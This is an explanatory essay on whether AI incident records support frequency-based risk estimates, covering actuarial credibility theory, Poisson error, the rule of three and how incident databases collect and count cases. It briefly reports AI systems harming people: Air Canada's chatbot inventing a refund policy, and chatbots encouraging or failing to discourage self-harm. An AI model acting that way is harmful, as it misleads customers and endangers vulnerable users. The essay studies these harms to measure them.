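# When AI incident data are rich enough to estimate risk from frequencies

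## What it takes to estimate risk from past incidents

Insurers and safety regulators estimate familiar risks by dividing the losses a group suffered over some period by the amount of activity that produced them. After some adjustment, they use the result as a guide to the next period. The method suits car crashes and house fires because the records are long and the number of cars and houses is known. Records of harm involving artificial intelligence (AI) are short and uneven. A few kinds of AI harm are already recorded well enough to estimate risk this way. For others, there is a count of incidents but no measure of activity to divide it by, or hardly a count at all.

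The question matters now because AI has spread faster than insurers have decided how to cover it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users since ChatGPT launched in 2022. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that a small market sells cover written for AI, while parts of the wider liability market exclude AI from their policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of the risk insurers carry from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human supervision) lies in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers have not priced it.

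### From a count to a premium

An AI incident is an event in which, according to some report, an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm. A claim is a demand for payment under an insurance policy. In 2022 Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to honour it. This incident would have become a claim only if the airline had asked an insurer to pay. Many incidents never become claims, because the loss is small, the victim never learns that AI played a part, or the policy excludes the loss.

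Exposure is the amount of activity that could have produced an incident. The insurance-pricing textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) gives standard units such as one house insured for one year or, for workplace injuries, each hundred dollars of payroll. For AI, the unit might be a mile driven, a conversation held or an insurance policy in force for a year. The choice matters because a firm that tries out a chatbot on ten customers and a firm that uses one to answer every customer each count as a single policy-year, though the second has far more chances for something to go wrong.

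Three ratios follow from these counts:

- Frequency is the number of incidents or claims divided by exposure.
- Severity is the average size of the loss when an incident or claim occurs.
- Pure premium is the expected loss per unit of exposure, which is frequency times severity.

Suppose an insurer covers small firms against mistakes by their chatbots and has received 40 claims over 20,000 policy-years. The frequency is 40 / 20,000, or 0.002 claims per policy-year. Actuaries usually multiply the frequency by a scale factor to make it easier to read, as in the formula the Casualty Actuarial Society (2001) teaches its students. Per 1,000 policy-years, the frequency is 2. If the 40 claims cost $600,000 in total, the severity, or average cost per claim, is $15,000, and the pure premium is 0.002 × $15,000 = $30 per policy-year. The customer pays more than $30 because the price also has to cover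 claims handling, other expenses and profit.

One more claim, for $600,000, would barely raise the frequency, from 40 claims to 41 on the same exposure, but it would double the pure premium to $60. A record can therefore be good enough to estimate how often something goes wrong but not how much it will cost.

### Why the count alone misleads

News stories about AI harm usually report a count, and a count can rise while the rate falls. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year and the press reports 100 harmful ones. The next year, people hold 50 million conversations and the press reports 200 harmful ones. The count has doubled, but the reported rate has dropped from 10 per million to 4.

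Even that rate may point the wrong way, because it leaves out a third quantity. Roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × share of incidents that reach the record.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes all three, and so do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. In the invented case, suppose that journalists caught one harmful conversation in 50 in the first year, then lost interest and caught one in 200 in the second:

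| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 50 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded rate per million | 10 | 4 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| True incidents | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| True rate per million | 500 | 800 |

The recorded rate fell by 60% while the true rate rose by 60%. Dividing by exposure corrects for changes in exposure, but not for changes in the share of incidents that are recorded.

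Real data show the same pattern and have the same weakness. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI, built one index of incidents and another of usage for the most advanced AI systems. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew almost fourfold and usage about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. They still find a fall when they leave out any single data series. But the incident index averages news reports and lawsuits with companies' own figures on banned accounts and removed content, and a ban reflects enforcement effort as much as harm. They also suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which is the problem shown in the table. A fall is plausible, but the 80% estimate is too unreliable to use for setting a price.

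Mengesha and colleagues made a narrower estimate of how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that such responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share of conversations with such responses fell from 60% to a third. The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which they applied to every other company's chatbot. When they allowed for the uncertainty, they found a 59% probability that the rate was falling as use grew, and a 32% probability that there was no clear trend.

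### Five conditions

For a past frequency to say something useful about future risk, five things have to hold.

1. The event has a definition that different people would apply in the same way. This fails when one entry in a database stands for a single death and the next for a company's estimate of thousands of conversations: when Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for the self-harm cases of 2025, twelve entries stood for anywhere between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.
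2. The record catches nearly every such event, or at least a known and steady share. This fails when the record depends on the press: Abraham and colleagues found that the same database never logged more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while California's mandatory reports ran as high as 22 collisions.
3. Somebody measures the exposure. This fails for deliberate misuse, since fraudsters do not declare how many people they tried to deceive.
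4. There are enough events. This fails when a harm is so rare that one more case would double the rate.
5. Losses are stable and independent enough for the past to inform the future. This fails when an update changes the system after its record has built up, or when a fault in one shared model hits many policyholders at once, which insurers call accumulation.

These five conditions closely resemble older tests for whether a risk is insurable. Leung and colleagues trace those tests to eight criteria that Berliner set out in 1982 and condense them to six, including a probability that someone can assess, losses that are independent of each other, and a premium that both sides will accept. The five conditions are less demanding because they concern only whether risk can be estimated by counting incidents, not whether anyone would sell or buy the policy. A risk that fails a condition may still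 be possible to estimate, but the estimate has to come from something other than a frequency. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers, with very little data, once put serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this to be the right order of magnitude. The same five conditions apply to every class of AI harm, from vehicle crashes and fraud to the failure of a model that thousands of firms share.

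The conditions also pull against each other. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement Of Principles Ratemaking* (2021) asks for groups of similar risks that are large enough to be statistically reliable, and concedes that splitting the data to make the groups more alike eventually leaves each one too small. AI makes this trade-off worse, because the system changes while the record accumulates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) works with about 116 million miles driven without a human driver in four cities, which sounds like plenty. More than 90% of those miles come from three metropolitan areas, however, and within each area they are spread thinly over software versions and quarters of the year. Each update may alter the claim rate. An actuary who pools all the versions has enough miles but may be averaging over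 different risks; one who keeps only the latest version has the right risk and few miles. (How much weight a thin record deserves is what actuaries call its credibility.)

The fifth condition requires, among other things, that failures be independent, and a record with few or no claims can hide the fact that they are not. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1-in-500 chance of a claim in any year, for an average of two claims a year. If the policies fail independently, ten years will bring about 20 claims, enough to estimate a rough rate. If they all rely on one AI model and fail together, there is a 98% chance that ten years will bring no claims, but any year in which the model fails will bring 1,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, ten years of claims data provide almost no information about it. Shared failures are a practical concern because,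 according to figures Trout and colleagues cite, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the general-purpose models on which other firms build.

### How much data is enough depends on the use

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm occurs, provided that the evidence ties the harm to the AI system. The Air Canada case established that a company can end up paying for what its chatbot makes up, and nobody needed to know how many conversations the chatbot had held. News-based databases are good for showing that a harm occurs but much worse for showing that it doesn't, because an empty record may only mean that no one was looking.

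Comparing two systems, or the same system in two different years, requires two rates, the same definition of an incident, similar conditions of use, and enough events to rule out chance. It doesn't require knowing either true rate. If the record misses half the incidents of both systems, the ratio between their rates is still right. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one period with another, assuming that the bias stays constant. If the bias differs, the comparison can rank the systems wrongly. Suppose the record shows 30 incidents per million uses for system A and 20 for system B. If it includes all of A's incidents but only half of B's, B's true rate is 40, which is higher than A's.

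To set a price, an insurer has to estimate the level of risk itself, in money, for a future period. The missing half cancelled out of the comparison, but it makes the premium too low. An insurer whose records caught only half the claims would charge for $30 of expected loss when the true figure was $60, assuming the recorded claims cost the same on average as the missing ones. Some claims are always missing at first because people report them months or years after the event. Werner and Modlin also stress that past costs matter only as far as they help to estimate future ones, so the actuary has to adjust them for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the mix of customers. For an AI product, the actuary would also have to adjust for changes in the product.

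The pure premium combines the frequency and severity of claims, and severity is easier to estimate from claims that don't involve AI. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates about the same legal cost as an employee who does it, so older claims can stand in for missing ones. There is no similar substitute for data on frequency. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, takes its severities from scenarios because systematic claim histories do not yet exist. It uses outside loss records to check the size of losses but not to estimate how often they happen.

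In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout and colleagues write that insurers entering a new market prefer to sell small or limited cover, spend little on modelling the risk in advance, and wait for losses to come in. Trout and colleagues doubt that waiting will work for AI agents. They use an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months, while a typical policy runs for a year. By the time a year's claims are in, customers may have stopped using the agents involved.

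## How many incidents make a rate credible

An insurer that plans to wait for claims before estimating a rate has to decide how many are enough. Actuarial textbooks most often give 1,082. That number is based on the assumptions that claims arrive independently, that they all cost the same, and that the underlying risk stays constant. It also depends on a chosen tolerance for error. AI claims are likely to violate these assumptions, and an insurer or regulator may want a different tolerance.

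### The error in a count

Take the insurer with 40 claims over 20,000 policy-years, or 2 per 1,000. Even if neither the chatbots nor the customers changed, the next 20,000 policy-years would probably not bring exactly 40 claims again. The usual model for this variation is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean. An insurer that expects n claims therefore faces a standard deviation of √n, and as a share of the count

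relative error = √n / n = 1/√n.

The insurer doesn't know the expected number of claims, so it uses the observed number instead. For 40 claims, the relative error is 16%. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 claims per 1,000 policy-years. The table repeats the calculation for other counts, using exact Poisson intervals, which are lopsided when the count is small.

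| Events | Relative error | 95% interval for the true rate, as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.56 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 40 | 16% | 0.71 to 1.36 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 1,082 | 3% | 0.94 to 1.06 |

Halving the relative error of an incident rate takes four times as many incidents. This error depends on the number of incidents and not on exposure, so four incidents in a thousand conversations and four in a billion give rates with the same relative error. Heavy use of a system reduces the error only if it produces more incidents.

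Even a complete record of incidents leaves random error in the rate. The CDC, the US public-health agency, has complete counts of deaths but still treats each year's number as one of many that could have arisen under the same circumstances. An AI regulator that managed to record every incident would need to treat its yearly counts the same way.

### When nothing has happened yet

The formula 1/√n breaks down at zero events, but the Poisson model still gives an answer. If the insurer should expect μ claims, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ). That probability falls to 5% when μ = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Had the expected number been above 3, at least one claim would have turned up more than 95% of the time, so

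95% upper limit ≈ 3 / exposure.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of operations. A company whose chatbot has gone 1,000 policy-years without a claim can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 per 1,000, which is higher than the 2 per 1,000 of the insurer with 40 claims. It would need 1,500 policy-years without a claim to lower its upper limit to 2 per 1,000. To rule out a rate above one per million conversations, it would need to have three million conversations checked and find no incidents.

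The checking matters because the rule assumes that every incident is recorded. If only a share s of incidents is recorded, the upper limit rises to 3 / (s × exposure). For example, if one incident in 50 is recorded, three million conversations with no recorded incidents are compatible with a rate as high as 50 incidents per million conversations.

Drug regulators already deal with this problem when side effects come to light only through voluntary reports after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to assign a frequency to such effects with the rule of three, using the number of patients they studied, and advises against using the rate of voluntary reports. As a result, an effect that nobody saw in a small trial may be given a higher frequency than it really has.

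The paradox arises because an upper limit is not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the upper limit, 3/13,000, as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. The paper's best estimate of the rate, 1/14,000, gives 5.3%, so the cautious figure for the test made the danger to the child look smaller.

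### Where 1,082 comes from

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013) defines credibility as the predictive value that an actuary attaches to a particular set of data in a given application. Data with low credibility deserve less than full weight when averaged with another rate, but they aren't necessarily wrong. Data have full credibility when the actuary is willing to use them alone.

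The classical way to set that level is to limit how far chance could have moved the observed rate. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a chapter that the Society of Actuaries has used to train its students, derive the number as follows:

1. Let n be the expected number of claims. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation is √n.
2. When n is large, the Poisson distribution is close to the normal bell curve, in which 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean.
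3. The actuary wants that 90% to lie within 5% of the expected number, and so sets 1.645√n equal to 0.05n.
4. Dividing both sides by 0.05√n gives √n = 1.645/0.05 = 32.9, and so n = 32.9² ≈ 1,082.

At 2 claims per 1,000 policy-years, 1,082 claims would take 541,000 policy-years, 27 times what the insurer in the example has.

Nothing in the derivation picks out 90% or 5%. Mahler and Dean tabulate the standard for other choices, and even this part of their table spans a range from 41 claims to over 66,000:

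| Probability of meeting the tolerance | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41 | 164 | 657 | 16,424 |
| 90% | 68 | 271 | 1,082 | 27,055 |
| 95% | 96 | 384 | 1,537 | 38,415 |
| 99% | 166 | 664 | 2,654 | 66,349 |

A regulator who wants to know whether a harm happens twice or four times per 1,000 uses could manage with 68 incidents. The US National Center for Health Statistics accepts far fewer. It treats a rate as reliable if it rests on at least 10 events and its 95% interval is no wider than 160% of the rate, according to *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards* (2023). A rate based on ten Poisson-distributed events passes, since the width of its interval is about 136% of the rate. Passing this test makes a rate fit to publish, but an actuary would need more events before ignoring every other source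 of information.

Longley-Cook, in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962), called the choice of probability and tolerance arbitrary. Longley-Cook thought a standard was useful mainly because it makes an insurer treat large and small bodies of data consistently, and that setting it too high makes premiums respond too slowly when accident conditions change. For a product that changes several times a year, avoiding that delay may be more important than consistency.

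The number is used well beyond the setting it came from. *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions* (Atkinson, 2019) describes a US tax rule that gives a pension plan's own death records full weight at 1,082 deaths, partial weight from 100 and none below that. The paper also notes that the Poisson model doesn't strictly suit deaths, since it allows the same person to die more than once.

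### Giving a thin record part of the weight

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims doesn't have to ignore them. It can average its own rate with some other estimate:

new estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × other rate,

where Z, the credibility, lies between 0 and 1. In the classical method

Z = √(n / 1,082).

Z is 0.5 for 270 claims and 0.19 for the 40 claims in the example. Suppose the insurer has also long covered mistakes by human customer-service staff and has received 5 claims per 1,000 policy-years for them. Its estimate for chatbots is then 0.19 × 2 + 0.81 × 5, or about 4.4 claims per 1,000 policy-years.

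The square root gives smaller records less weight, which keeps chance variation at the level the actuary has already agreed to accept. A rate from 40 claims has a relative error of 1/√40, or 15.8%. Multiplying the rate by 0.19 reduces the error it contributes to 3.0%, which is the relative error of a rate from 1,082 claims.

In this example the record of human staff gets 81% of the weight, and the formula includes no test of whether that record is relevant. Atkinson calls this a potentially large flaw because the method treats the other rate as fully credible, so that rate may get more weight than it deserves. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to use outside data only if the data resemble the risk in question, or if the actuary can adjust them until they do. Where no such data exist, the board leaves the matter to professional judgment. A new kind of AI product will often require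 that judgment, because it has too few claims of its own to estimate a rate and the record of human staff may describe a different kind of mistake.

### When losses differ in size

The figure of 1,082 applies to frequency. An insurer needs the pure premium, which also depends on what each claim costs, and costs vary. Actuaries measure this variation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of losses divided by their mean.

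If claims follow the Poisson model and their sizes don't depend on their number, the variance of the total loss from n expected claims is n × (mean² + standard deviation²). Dividing by the square of the expected total, (n × mean)², gives a relative variance of (1 + CV²)/n, where frequency alone had 1/n. The number of claims needed for full credibility rises by the same factor:

claims needed = 1,082 × (1 + CV²).

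In an example from Mahler and Dean, losses average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $4,000, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 2. The standard for full credibility is then 5,410 claims. A CV of 3 would raise it to about 10,800 claims.

A CV of 3 multiplies the number of claims required by ten. Losses have roughly that CV when one claim in ten accounts for nearly all of the cost and the other nine are trivial. The total then depends almost entirely on the expensive tenth, so the insurer needs ten times as many claims to collect the same number of informative ones.

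For the insurer with 40 claims, a CV of 3 raises the relative error from 16% to 50%. Its pure premium of $30 then has a standard error of $15, and the credibility of its own record drops from 0.19 to 0.06. An insurer can still use 1,082 claims as its standard for pure premiums, which Longley-Cook thought defensible because the tolerance was arbitrary. With a CV of 3, though, this means accepting an error of up to 16% instead of the intended 5%.

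### Weighing a record against its alternatives

The square-root rule gives 40 claims the same weight whether the other rate comes from nearly identical products or from wildly different ones. A method that the Swiss actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published in 1970 takes this into account. The weight is

Z = w / (w + K),

where w is the exposure behind the product's own record. K is a ratio: the variance that chance produces in one unit of exposure, divided by the variance of the true rates across products. The first quantity says how noisy the product's own record is. The second says how poor a guide the average of all products would be to this one.

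Suppose chatbots average 2 claims per 1,000 policy-years, or 0.002 per policy-year. Under the Poisson model, the chance variance per policy-year is also 0.002. Suppose also that the true rates of different chatbots have a standard deviation of 0.001, half the mean. The variance between chatbots is then 0.001², or 0.000001, and K = 0.002 / 0.000001 = 2,000 policy-years. If the chatbots are much more alike, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the mean, K rises to 50,000. The table compares the weights with those of the square-root rule.

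| Policy-years | Expected claims | Square-root rule | Products differ widely (K = 2,000) | Products are alike (K = 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 200,000 | 400 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 541,000 | 1,082 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.92 |

If chatbots differ as much as in the first case, four claims are enough to give a product's own record half the weight. A record that small has a relative error of 50%, but the average across products is also an imprecise estimate of that product's rate. More generally, when claims follow the Poisson model, a record reaches half weight at 1/s² expected claims, where s is the standard deviation of claim rates between products divided by the mean rate.

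The weight has no threshold. As the open textbook chapter openacttexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* notes, it approaches 1 as data accumulate but never gets there. A Bayesian statistician, who starts from a prior belief and updates it with data, arrives at the same formula by another route. Suppose the prior belief about a new chatbot's claim rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The updated estimate is then

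(prior claims + observed claims) / (prior exposure + observed exposure).

With K = 2,000, the prior is equivalent to 4 claims in 2,000 policy-years. If the chatbot then produces 5 claims in its first 1,000 policy-years, the estimate is (4 + 5) / (2,000 + 1,000), or 3 per 1,000, which lies between the prior rate of 2 and the observed rate of 5. If it produces none, the estimate is 4/3,000, or 1.3 per 1,000. Each claim moves the estimate a little, so the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the data rather than whether there are "enough" of them.

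K is hard to estimate because the insurer needs to know how much true rates vary between products, and it can learn that only from several comparable products with records of their own. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses four cities and gives their individual records weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Without such a group, actuaries sometimes choose K by judgment, as the openacttexts chapter acknowledges. The formula makes that judgment explicit but doesn't correct it if it is wrong.

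Judgment affects a rate estimate most when no events have been observed. Winkler and colleagues show this with a textbook case about a dye used in medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's rate at 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead started from a prior centred on the old dye's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%, and got an upper limit of 0.11%. The first limit is 16 times the second, though both use the same data. Priors designed to carry no information don't remove the need for judgment, because in this case they give upper limits anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%.

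They make a good argument that an analyst should use everything known and say so openly, but their example also shows how much a prior can affect an estimate. After the 167 patients, their best estimate of the reaction rate fell from 0.15% to 0.022%, a sevenfold drop. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in a group that small. Most of the drop comes from the shape of the prior, which put much of its weight on rates very close to zero. The dye also had a predecessor with a known rate, which many AI products lack.

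### Why 1,000 incidents can count as 39

So far we have treated each claim as separate evidence about a fixed risk. Insurers' data rarely meet those assumptions, and AI data are likely to violate them in at least three ways, each of which leaves less evidence than the number of claims suggests.

Claims provide less evidence about the average AI system when the systems' true rates differ. Suppose 1,000 claims come from 20 systems, about 50 from each, and the standard deviation of the systems' true rates is half their mean. If those rates follow a gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. The variance of one system's count is then 50 + (0.5 × 50)² = 675, which is 13.5 times the mean, whereas in the Poisson model the two are equal. Mahler and Dean multiply the full-credibility standard by this ratio. Dividing the number of claims by it has the same effect, so the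 1,000 claims provide as much evidence about the average system as about 74 claims would under the Poisson model.

Collecting more claims from the same 20 systems would hardly help. The evidence could never be worth more than 20/0.5², or 80 claims, because the insurer has still seen only 20 systems. This limit matters when the insurer wants a rate for a new system, since its sample is then 20 systems. It matters less if the insurer will cover the same 20 systems next year in the same proportions, because the record already reflects the differences between them.

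Incidents may also come in groups that share a cause, such as a faulty update that affects every customer who received it. Mahler and Dean use dice to illustrate the effect on variance. Suppose somebody draws two dice from a mixed collection of four-, six- and eight-sided dice and adds up the rolls. The variance of the total is 5.2 if the two draws are independent, but 6.1 if both dice are always of the same kind, because drawing an eight-sided pair tends to raise both rolls.

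For a group of m dice of the same kind, the variance of the total is m × (variance within a kind) + m² × (variance between kinds). The second term grows with the square of the group. Let ρ be the share of a single roll's variance that comes from the differences between kinds, which is also the correlation between two rolls in the same group. The total then works out at 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent dice. Applied to incidents, this gives a rough formula for how many independent ones a clustered record is worth:

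effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Take 1,000 incidents in groups of 50 with ρ = 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the record is worth about 39 independent incidents. An analyst who overlooked the clustering would report a relative error of 3%, when the true figure is 16%. With ρ = 0.1, the same record would be worth 169 incidents. With ρ = 1, each group counts as a single event and the record is worth 20. (The failure of a model that every policyholder relies on is the limiting case, with one group and one event.)

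The formula needs a value for ρ, which measures how strongly losses cluster, and estimating it takes data from many groups. An insurer that has seen only two bad updates can't estimate ρ well, but it can record the model and version behind each claim so that someone can estimate it later.

**The system changes.** Old claims may describe a product that no longer exists. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to consider how well recent experience predicts compared with older experience, but prescribes no formula. One simple approach is to give old data a half-life. Suppose an insurer counts both claims and exposure at half value once they are six months old, at a quarter after a year, and so on. If it writes the same amount of business every month, the total can never exceed

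6 / ln 2 ≈ 8.7 months

of current exposure, however far back the record goes. One year of data counts as 6.5 months, two years as 8.1 and five years as just under 8.7.

This limits credibility. In the earlier case where K is 2,000 policy-years, an insurer covering 1,000 firms at a time would see its own record slowly approach full weight if the product were stable. With a six-month half-life, the record never counts for more than about 720 policy-years, and its weight never passes 0.27. The insurer can raise this limit by covering more firms, but not by waiting. To reach the classical standard of 1,082 claims under the same half-life, it would need about 125 claims every month.

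The half-life is a guess, and a smooth decline may be wrong because an update can change a system overnight or change nothing that affects claims. The robotaxi pricing model instead gives each software version its own effect on the claim rate and estimates that effect partly from other versions' data. This works only if each version has some data of its own.

These reductions compound. Suppose the 1,000 incidents arrived evenly over five years, in groups of 50 with ρ = 0.5. The half-life cuts them to about 144, and clustering cuts that to fewer than 6. The square-root rule would give this record a weight of 0.07.

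### When a few losses dominate the average

Large differences in severity cause more trouble than the factor 1 + CV² suggests. If 9,999 out of 10,000 claims for a class of AI failure cost $10,000 each and the last costs $500 million, the true average is about $60,000. An insurer that collects 1,000 claims cannot get an average close to that. It has a 90% chance of seeing none of the $500 million claims, and would then calculate an average of $10,000, a sixth of the true figure. If it sees one, it calculates about $510,000, more than eight times the true figure.

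In this example the CV is about 83, and the formula requires roughly 7.5 million claims for full credibility. Even that may be too few, because the formula relies on the normal approximation, and Mahler and Dean warn that the more skewed the losses are, the more claims the approximation needs to be useful.

For some loss distributions, no number of claims is large enough. Actuaries often model large losses with the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss above x is (θ/(θ + x))^α. The constant θ sets the scale, and a smaller α gives a heavier tail, meaning that large losses become rare more slowly. In the notation of the openacttexts chapter, the standard for the pure premium is 1,082 × E(X²)/E(X)², where E(X) is the average loss and E(X²) is the average squared loss. For a Pareto distribution, this ratio is 2(α − 1)/(α − 2), so the standard is about 4,300 claims when α is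 3, about 6,500 when it is 2.5 and about 23,800 when it is 2.1. When α is 2 or less, the average squared loss is infinite and no finite number of claims meets the standard.

The average loss is still finite when α is above 1, so more data help, but slowly. When α is 1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as many claims, compared with four times as many for ordinary losses. When α is 1 or below, there is no finite average to estimate. A short record can't distinguish a tail that needs several thousand claims from one for which no number would be enough, because an estimate of α from 40 large losses has a standard error of around 0.3 when the true value is 2.

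None of this affects estimates of frequency. For severity, Mahler and Dean describe capping losses as common practice, because it lowers the CV and so raises the credibility of the data. If the policy in the example pays at most $1 million per claim, the insurer's average cost is about $10,100 and full credibility takes roughly 2,100 claims, down from 7.5 million. The other $49,900 of the average loss falls on the policyholder or the people harmed. With the cap, the insurer may be able to price its policy from past claims, but a regulator concerned with the whole loss still cannot estimate it that way.

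## What AI incident databases count and what they miss

For most kinds of AI harm, the only public counts available to an insurer or regulator without claims data come from three databases that rely mainly on news reports: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. They differ in how they define an incident and in whether people or software decide which incidents to include.

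### How an event becomes a record

An event enters the AI Incident Database after someone publishes a report about it, someone submits that report, and an editor accepts it. According to Our World in Data, the entries cover cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. The founders deliberately kept the database's scope broad. Examples on its website include a driverless car that kills a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash.

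Editors gather all reports of the same event under one incident ID, and analysts usually count these IDs. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five reports each. The companies involved are invited to respond, but very few have, so the details of what went wrong usually come from journalists.

People also review the entries in the AIAAIC repository. Its definition of an incident, as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), requires a sudden event that becomes public. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents from these two databases and point out that slow harms, such as a gradual loss of value in human creative work, rarely produce a single event to record.

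The OECD's monitor works without human editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process it has used since November 2024:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events".
2. A small language model reads summaries of the events that mention AI and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
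3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them becomes the event's label.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that it judges to be the same.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Coverage of a crash in January, a lawsuit over it in June and a verdict the next year could therefore produce three records of the same harm.

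These choices lead to very different totals. The AI Incident Database had reached ID 1,618 by the end of July 2026, while the OECD's monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases, dropped hazards, and counted each episode and its later lawsuits as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

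The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk, cause and severity. It collects no incidents of its own. Of the three, severity matters most to an insurer, and people agree on it least. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated ten incidents for severity on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

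On all five classification schemes, the best of the eight language models in the pilot agreed with the experts' final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but only after the researchers revised its instructions and retested it on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger test with held-out incidents. Even if the model passes, an agreement of 0.31 between experts is a low standard. These severity ratings don't yet meet the first of the five conditions, a consistent definition.

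### Why the counts rise

The AI Incident Database is growing faster than it was a year ago. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new IDs for May to July 2026, and Atherton's earlier roundups give the figures for the preceding quarters:

| Period | New incident IDs | Number added | Roundup |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | Atherton, November 2025 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | Atherton, February 2026 |
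| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | Atherton, May 2026 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | Atherton, August 2026 |

Each incident ID is counted in the quarter when an editor created it, and the event may be much older, so the last quarter's 36% increase doesn't show that AI caused 36% more harm. Of the first 122 entries in the latest batch, only 41 have an incident date between May and July 2026, and one dates from 2020.

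The editors' interests also shape the record. When reports of AI-generated videos appeared around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton, an editor of the database, searched local coverage for earlier cases. As a result, Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence operations in that batch. Atherton warns against treating these entries as a measure of frequency, which would imply that Kosovo had more AI-driven political manipulation than the rest of the world combined. A few months earlier, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans, and the batch of entries from that time contains a cluster of fake medical adverts from Bulgaria and Croatia, most of them from 2024.

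These searches make the database a more useful collection of cases because they find harms that the English-language press ignored. But they also make its growth rate harder to interpret, since a quarterly rise in entries could come from more searching by the editor or from more harm in the world.

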